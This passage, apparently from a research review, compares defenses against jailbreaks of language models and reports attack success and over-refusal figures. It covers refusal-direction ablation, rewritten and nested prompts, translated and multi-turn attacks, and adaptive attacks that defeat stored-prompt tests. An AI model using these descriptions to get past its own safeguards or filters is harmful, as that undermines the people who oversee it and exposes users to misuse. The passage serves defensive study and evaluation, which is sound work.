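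ReFAT's regular recomputation should reduce this problem, but it has appeared in other defenses. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (Abbas, Petrova et al., 2025) studied a version of Llama 2 7B trained with perturbed activations. Removing refusal directions taken from other versions of the model weakened its refusals less than removing its own. With its own direction removed, it refused 16.9% of harmful requests, compared with 20.4% for the original model in the same test. That gap is within sampling error, so the training gave no clear protection against a recomputed direction.

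*Fool's Gold*, a 2026 paper on protecting open models, reports a similar failure in a defense built to keep attackers from finding the refusal direction. Attacks succeeded 65% of the time once attackers estimated the direction again on the defended model. Such attacks require access to the model's activations, so they mainly threaten models with public weights.

Independent tests of ReFAT are scarce. Coalson and Hong (2026) left it out of their comparison in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* because it had no official code and they could not reliably reproduce its results. They tested a related method, DeepRefusal, instead.

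*Beyond Surface Alignment* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces DeepRefusal, which removes the refusal direction at random layers and tokens during training. It also trains the model to refuse after the start of a harmful reply. Unlike ReFAT, it uses one direction computed before training, because Xie and colleagues found directions recomputed during training were unstable.

Coalson and Hong made new attacks against DeepRefusal versions of five models. Adversarial suffixes succeeded 1.5% to 11% of the time, and prompts rewritten by another model succeeded 4.5% to 26% of the time. In most cases, these rates are much lower than for the original models, but all five models also answered fewer safe prompts. Gemma 2 2B answered 34% of safe XSTest prompts, down from 98%.

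One training method tries to create several independent routes to refusal. In each of ten rounds, it finds a direction that controls refusal, removes it along with all the earlier ones, and trains the model to refuse without them. In Llama 3 8B, removing all ten directions from the finished model raised the attack success rate only from 0% to 1%. When training removed only the newest direction in each round, the same test raised the rate to 97%. Learning many refusal directions therefore made the model robust only when it was also trained to refuse without the earlier ones.

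Across the five models and six types of attack, attacks succeeded an average of 1.6% of the time against this method, compared with 3.3% against DeepRefusal, and models defended with it also answered more safe prompts on average. But an attack that reverses word order still succeeded 21.5% of the time on Gemma 2 9B, even though it was not tailored to the defended model.

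## Whether fixes built from known attacks stop new ones

R2D2 and ReFAT generate their own attacks, or the internal effects of attacks, during training. Developers often start from something narrower, such as a few prompts that got past a deployed model. A patch built from those prompts may also have to stop the same method applied to another request, an altered version of the method, or a method from another family. Attackers who know about the patch may also adapt to it. A patch that stops attacks very different from its training data is better evidence of a simple boundary, provided it hasn't just made the model refuse more of everything.

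### Variants of an attack already seen

*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) studied how well a developer can repair a system using very few examples of a new attack. Published defenses had often failed within hours of release, so the researchers looked for a quick way to repair a system after each new attack instead of trying to withstand every attack from the start.

The researchers used six attack methods, including one that uses another language model to rewrite a request, one that encodes it in a cipher and one that leads up to it over several turns. The defense started with as little as one successful prompt per method. A language model then wrote up to 1,000 variants for each method, each copying the style of a successful prompt but making a different harmful request. The researchers trained a guard model on the successful prompts, the variants and harmless prompts,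 and used it to screen the input to GPT-4o and two smaller models.

With one observed prompt per attack method, the guard cut the success rate of the same methods on new requests by 99.6% (about 250-fold) and that of altered versions by 93.6% (about 16-fold). The altered cipher attack, for example, used a code that was not in the training prompts.

Adding variety to the training prompts cut the share of attacks that succeeded from about 12% without machine-written variants to about 1.3% with 1,000 variants per method, averaged over both test sets. The training set without variants repeated the observed prompts to reach the same size, so the gain did not come from the amount of data. Using the strongest language model instead of the weakest to write the variants helped less, cutting the success rate by about 40%, and some stronger models did worse than weaker ones.

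Peng and colleagues also tried a much simpler patch, in which a language model wrote text patterns that match the observed attacks and software blocked any prompt containing them. With one example per method, this cut the success of familiar attacks more than 15-fold. But the patterns lost far more of their effect on altered versions than the trained guard did, as one would expect from a patch that closely matches the attacks it was built from.

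The researchers prepared the test prompts in advance, so none of these attacks was adaptive. The altered versions only imitate what an attacker might do next. The researchers acknowledge that attackers who know about the technique might design new methods to get around it.

The guard caused little over-refusal, partly because the researchers set its threshold to keep the original refusal rate. They measured refusals on WildChat, a collection of real user prompts. Its creators had filtered out inappropriate content, and the guard's harmless training prompts came from the same collection. This test would probably miss new refusals of harmless prompts that look dangerous, such as those in XSTest.

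Every method in the test had also supplied training examples, so the experiment does not show whether a guard trained on five methods would stop the sixth. Even if it would not, quick repair could still be useful. If a new family of attacks appears every 50 days and the developer finds and patches each one within five days, attackers have a working method at most 10% of the time. Peng and colleagues point out that these short periods matter less if an attacker needs long access to do harm, and that quick repair may be inadequate if a single reply can cause serious damage. The developer also has to notice each attack, which the benchmark assumes will happen.

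### New requests under familiar attacks

Xu and colleagues wanted to know whether newer models look safe on HarmBench only because their training data included it. They fine-tuned two older models, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, on HarmBench. They then ran the same 13 attack methods with HarmBench's harmful requests and with new ones that overlap as little as possible with HarmBench in wording and meaning.

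On HarmBench, the average success rate fell by 27.9 percentage points, from 60.0% to 32.1%. On the new requests it fell by 26.1 points, from 58.7% to 32.6%. At face value, nearly all the protection carried over to requests that were not in the tuning data.

However, the detailed results seem to contain an error. The 13 success rates for the tuned Mistral on HarmBench are identical to the 13 for the tuned Qwen on the new requests. Two different models are very unlikely to match on every attack, so one set of numbers is probably a copy of the other. In the remaining results, the attack success rate fell from 56% to 36% for Qwen on HarmBench and from 55% to 37% for Mistral on the new requests. Tuning on HarmBench therefore seems to have helped Mistral with new requests. But neither model has usable results on both sets of requests, so it is unclear how much of the protection carried over.

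The benefit of tuning also varied greatly by attack, even with the same methods in both tests. For Mistral on the new requests, the success rate of an attack that mutates stock templates fell from 62% to 10%. The rate fell only from 86% to 84% for an attack that nests the request inside another task, and it rose from 38% to 46% for one that disguises the request as code.

Several of the 13 methods revise their prompts in response to the model's replies, so they could adapt to the tuned models to some extent, but none was designed to defeat this tuning. The comparison does not include an over-refusal rate, so some of the improvement could have come from the tuned models refusing more requests of every kind.

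### Rebuilding later attacks from earlier ones

A patch could stop a new family of attacks if the family reuses old tactics. Dabas, Huynh and colleagues (2025) propose in *Adversarial Déjà Vu* that most new jailbreaks do this. They collected attacks from 32 papers published between November 2022 and November 2024 and used language models to extract the tactics, which they call skills, from each attack prompt. One skill, making a request look academic, appears in two quite different attacks.

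The papers yielded 16,901 skills, many of them nearly the same. The researchers compressed them into a dictionary of about 397 components using sparse dictionary learning, which represents each skill as a vector and describes it as a weighted sum of a few components, as sparse autoencoders do with activations. Suppose the dictionary contains (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). A new skill at (1.6, 0.8) is the sum of the first and last components, so two nonzero weights describe it exactly. A language model then writes a readable name and description for each component.

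To test the idea, Dabas and colleagues built the dictionary only from attacks that appeared before 15 August 2024 and used it to reconstruct skills from later attacks. On average, about five to seven components were enough. The reconstructions improved as the dictionary covered more attacks and then levelled off, which they take as a sign that new attacks contain fewer and fewer new tactics.

This is good evidence that published attacks resemble one another, but describing an attack afterwards is much easier than predicting it. There are about 80 billion ways to choose five components out of 397, too many for a developer to train on. The sample may also overstate how much attackers repeat themselves, because researchers who publish attacks read and build on each other's papers, while someone with a private attack may have started from different ideas.

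The training experiment is therefore more informative about patches. Dabas and colleagues combined several components at a time to rewrite harmful requests, then trained Llama-3.1-8B and Zephyr-7B on the results. The trained models became substantially more robust to attacks absent from training, including some that unfold over several turns. The best of them also resisted most attack families better than OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini, with a similar rate of over-refusal.

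Covering more skills helped in a way that adding more examples of the same skills did not. Resistance to elaborate attacks also required training on combinations of several skills. Both findings match *Rapid Response*, where variety in the training prompts made the guard much stronger. The test used attacks that other researchers had designed, so it covers new families of attack but not an attacker who studies the trained model and looks for a tactic outside the dictionary.

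In *Lifelong Safety Alignment for Language Models*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) alternated between training an attacker model and a defender model. The attacker looks for new tactics, starting with ideas that GPT-4o extracted from research papers on jailbreaks, and the defender learns to resist what the attacker finds.

After one round of training, the new attacker often got past two existing defenses. It succeeded 73% of the time against a model protected by representation rerouting, which changes the internal activations that lead to harmful output, and its prompts worked 57% of the time on a model trained with perturbed activations. Further rounds of training reduced the attacker's success rate against the defender to 7%.

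The attacker in this experiment adapts, but the defender's training data came from that same attacker. The 7% therefore measures resistance to an attacker the defender was trained against, and a different one might do better. It also does not measure how many harmless requests the defender refuses.

### Keeping activations inside a boundary

Adversarial suffixes with unrelated wording often suppress refusal by moving activations in similar ways, so a fix that acts on activations might stop attacks that look nothing alike as text. In *Shaping the Safety Boundaries*, Gao, Geng and colleagues (2025) tried such a fix after mapping the activations of 32,507 benign, harmful and jailbreak prompts, mainly in Vicuna-7B.

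In two-dimensional projections of these activations, harmful requests that the model refused formed a compact cluster. Most successful jailbreaks lay outside it, and the shift was largest in the early and middle layers. The researchers conclude that refusal occupies a closed region and that attacks move activations out of it in any direction. If the region were a half-space, only movement toward one side would end refusal.

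They also argue that earlier studies used too few prompts. With about 100 harmful and 100 benign prompts, a straight line separated the two groups' activations in one two-dimensional projection. With 5,000 of each, the groups overlapped. The warning about small samples is useful, but overlap in two dimensions does not rule out a flat boundary in the full space. For example, a plane can separate the points (0, 0, 1) and (0, 0, −1), but they coincide if a projection drops the third coordinate.

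Gao and colleagues tested this more directly by shifting activations a distance r in random directions. The refusal rate fell as r grew, most steeply between 10 and 20 at the first layer. Deeper layers needed larger shifts. This is consistent with a closed region, although a large random shift can also disrupt a model in ways unrelated to crossing a boundary.

Their patch, Activation Boundary Defense, pulls extreme coordinates back toward the average. At selected layers, it replaces each coordinate x with

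x′ = α tanh(β(x − μ)) + μ,

where μ is the average value at that layer and α and β control the strength. The function tanh stays between −1 and 1, so x′ can never be more than α away from μ. With μ = 0, α = 2 and β = 0.5, a coordinate of 0.2 becomes 0.199, while a coordinate of 6 becomes 1.99. Ordinary activations therefore hardly change, and outlying ones move a long way.

An automatic search selected the layers and strengths using 400 harmful requests and one attack, an adversarial suffix shared by all the requests. For Vicuna-7B, it selected layers 5 and 12. The researchers then tested the patch on 50 other requests with four attacks. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded before and after the patch.

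| Attack | Vicuna 7B, before | Vicuna 7B, after | Llama 2 7B, before | Llama 2 7B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suffixes made for each request | 96 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| Evolved readable prompts (AutoDAN) | 94 | 56 | 2 | 0 |
| Rewriting by another model (PAIR) | 70 | 24 | 28 | 8 |
| Nested fictional scenes (DeepInception) | 90 | 42 | 26 | 0 |

In both models, the patch stopped all the suffix attacks, the type most like the attack used in the search. It also reduced the success of the other three attacks, so some of the protection carried over to new families. But in Vicuna, those three still succeeded between 24% and 56% of the time. The paper's headline figure, an average of more than 98% of attacks stopped, is close to the Llama 2 results but far above Vicuna's average of about 70%. Gao and colleagues suggest that Vicuna's boundary is less clear because it had little safety training. If so,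 this kind of patch mostly restores refusals that a model already learned.

All four attacks are standard, and none was designed to get around the penalty. The patch did not make ordinary replies worse. On 1,000 varied instructions, Vicuna's average quality score was 3.33 out of 5 with the patch and 3.28 without it. Another defense, which first asks the model to analyze the user's intention, stopped every attack on Vicuna in the table but lowered the score to 2.69. These scores do not measure how often the model refuses harmless prompts that look dangerous.

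A patch on activations may not need example attacks. *Steering Beyond the Support*, a 2026 paper, starts from the activations of plain harmful requests and shifts them in many directions to simulate what a jailbreak might do. It then trains a small mechanism to push the shifted activations back toward refusal while leaving benign ones unchanged. ReFAT also changes activations instead of using attack prompts, but its only change is to remove the refusal direction.

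On three models and six well-known attack families, attack success rates were mostly below 5%. The simulated activations also came to cover more of the directions in which real jailbreaks move, which may explain why the patch worked on attacks left out of its training. The tests used only well-known families, so the result does not cover attacks tailored to the defense. The paper describes the effect on harmless requests as small.

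### Training on one attack family

The clearest comparison between training on one family and training on several comes from Obidov, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *AttentionSwitch*. Their patch leaves a model's weights alone and changes the strength of some of its attention heads. Each head adds a vector o to the activation at each token, and the patch replaces it with a·o, where

a = exp(λ tanh(s)).

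The number s depends on the head's query, the vector that determines which earlier tokens the head draws on. With λ = log 5, the factor a lies between 1/5 and 5. If s is zero, a is 1 and the head works as usual. Training determines how s is computed and which 20% of heads the patch may adjust.

The training set had only 30 prompts, 15 harmful and 15 harmless. In the main version, the harmful prompts were five plain requests, five attacks written by people and five prompts with adversarial suffixes. Three other versions each took all 15 harmful prompts from one of these sources. Obidov and colleagues tested every version on 2,115 harmful prompts from nine attack types and on the safe prompts of XSTest. The table gives average percentages over five models with 7 to 27 billion parameters.

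| Harmful training prompts | Human-written attacks | Suffixes | Rewriting by another model | All nine types | Safe prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 42.8 | 30.5 | 51.1 | 28.8 | 8.6 |
| Plain requests only | 5.6 | 4.4 | 6.2 | 3.6 | 10.3 |
| Human-written attacks only | 1.1 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 11.1 |
| Suffixes only | 6.3 | 1.9 | 7.7 | 2.8 | 11.4 |
| All three | 11.3 | 2.4 | 7.7 | 3.4 | 10.1 |

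Training on one source gave about the same overall protection as training on three. Training on plain requests alone, which contain no attack, cut the success of human-written attacks from 43% to 6%. If each family of attacks exploited a separate weakness, this training should have done little against any of them. The result fits a shared weakness much better, such as a weak connection between recognizing harm and refusing.

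Six of the nine attack types are machine-found strings of tokens, so the set is less varied than it looks. The most useful test of transfer is the attack in which another model rewrites the prompt, because no version was trained on it. Its success rate fell from 51% to between 1.5% and 8%, depending on the training prompts. Small differences between the rows may reflect which 15 harmful prompts the researchers happened to use, especially where each source supplied only five.

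These results all come from stored prompts. Obidov and colleagues also tested models trained on plain requests against new attacks, using two methods that improved their prompts against the defended model. New suffixes succeeded 11.1% of the time, compared with 4.4% for stored ones, and new rewritten prompts succeeded 18.5% of the time, compared with 6.2%. The two adaptive attacks averaged 14.8%, well below their 40.8% on the original models but nearly three times the average for stored prompts, so testing with stored prompts alone had overstated how well the patch worked.

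One of the widest gaps between stored and new attacks was for rewritten prompts on Llama 3.1 8B. Without the patch, they succeeded 28.5% of the time. With it, stored prompts succeeded 1.7% of the time and new ones 21.7%. Each test used 235 prompts, so the difference between 28.5% and 21.7% could be due to chance. A developer who only replayed stored attacks would have concluded that the patch had almost solved the problem in this model.

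The patch raised refusals of safe XSTest prompts only slightly, from 8.6% to between 10% and 11.4%. Ordinary fine-tuning with the same 30 prompts from all three sources stopped 96.1% of attacks, close to the 96.6% for *AttentionSwitch*, but the fine-tuned models refused 82% of the safe prompts. Fine-tuning would seem to have generalized just as well if it were judged only by its effect on unseen attacks.

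### Whether probes recognize new attack families

Probes that Kirch and colleagues trained on some families of attacks usually failed to recognize successful attacks from other families, which is some evidence against a single shared weakness. They took the ten most successful of their 35 attack methods and left each one out of training in turn. Accuracy on the omitted method was often worse than random guessing, which can happen when a feature that accompanies success in familiar attacks accompanies failure in a new one.

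This is consistent with *AttentionSwitch*, where a probe had to predict which harmful requests would get a harmful answer. A patch only has to make the model refuse them all, so the *AttentionSwitch* result is better evidence against a universal sign of a successful jailbreak than against a universal fix.

Kirch and colleagues also used their probes to shift activations toward refusal. The shifts reduced harmful replies about as much as safety fine-tuning did, and they chose shift sizes that limited the damage to general knowledge. But they tested the shifts on 100 plain harmful requests, without attacks, and did not measure over-refusal in that test. The experiment shows that the features affect behavior, but it does not test whether the shifts protect against a new family of attacks.

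A classifier that checks activations for harm can work against many attack methods, but not all. Xu and colleagues tested one called Hidden State Guard on Mistral-7B and Llama 3 8B against 13 attack methods. For 11 of them, it stopped more than 96% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, but for the other two it stopped only 20% to 49%. One of these two methods spreads a request over several turns, and the other translates it into other languages.

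The weak result on translated requests agrees with Ifebi and colleagues' finding that models sometimes fail to recognize harm in languages with little training data. The attacks were standard methods, not designed to defeat this guard. Accuracy on harmless mathematics and logic problems hardly changed, but those problems are a poor test of over-refusal on prompts that look dangerous.

### Classifiers around deployed models

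Commercial developers can combine a trained model with filters they update separately. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes such a system from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Its "constitution" is a written description of which kinds of content are harmful and which are acceptable. Language models use it to generate large numbers of training examples for the filters, so Anthropic can respond to a new threat by changing the description and generating new data. This resembles *Rapid Response*, but it starts from a category of harmful content instead of an observed attack.

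One classifier screens the user's input and another screens the model's output as the model writes it. The output classifier can stop an attack whatever the prompt looks like, as long as the harmful answer is recognizable. That should help against new families of attacks, because attackers can disguise a request in many ways but still need a usable answer. The input classifier blocks attempts to get around the output classifier, such as requests for a disguised answer.

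The system mainly targets universal jailbreaks, which are single strategies that work on many harmful requests. Anthropic tested it with thousands of hours of red teaming, in which people try to break a system to find its weaknesses. Red teaming is adaptive because testers can change their approach when an attempt fails. Resisting universal jailbreaks doesn't mean resisting every attack, since a system can block every reusable strategy that testers find and still answer an occasional harmful request.

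*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes an improved version. Its output classifier examines each reply together with the conversation that led to it, because a reply that uses agreed code words may look harmless without the message that defined them. The system also uses probes on the model's activations, and a cascade in which a lightweight classifier checks everything and a more compute-intensive one checks only what the first flags.

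Suppose a cascade checks every message with a small classifier that uses 1 unit of compute, then sends only the flagged messages to a large classifier that uses 20. If the small classifier flags 5% of harmless messages, checking a harmless message takes 1 + 0.05 × 20 = 2 units on average, instead of 20 with the large classifier alone. If the large classifier wrongly confirms 2% of the flagged harmless messages, the cascade blocks only 0.1% of harmless traffic. But if each classifier catches 95% of the attacks it checks, the cascade catches only 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%, because the large classifier never checks the attacks that the small one misses.

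The paper reports strong protection against universal jailbreaks, with few enough false alarms for commercial use, but it lists better resistance to disguised content as a goal for future work.

A deployed model can resist one family of attacks almost completely and remain vulnerable to another. In an outside test, Xu and colleagues ran their 13 attacks on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a 2025 model, through its public interface. The attacks succeeded 23.2% of the time on average. The attack that mutates stock templates worked 1% of the time on Claude, compared with 92.5% on the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo. The attack that nests a request inside another task still worked on Claude 79.5% of the time. The test used HarmBench requests and did not isolate the effect of any filter, so it does not measure how well the Constitutional Classifiers work. It also gives no over-refusal rate for Claude.

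Anthropic considers its current filters inadequate for its next models. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that on November 30, 2026, the company paused the general release of new advanced models. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the pause would last until the company's filters against misuse improve. The decision reflects the company's judgment of the risk and does not measure how often attacks get through or how many harmless requests the filters block.

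Amodei also announced a separate delay of at least six weeks in training the next model. No particular incident prompted the delay, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). Amodei called for mandatory testing by government agencies or organizations they license, and for independent evaluators to work inside AI companies with nearly the same access as employees. With that access, evaluators could design attacks based on how a filter actually works and check its false alarms on real traffic.
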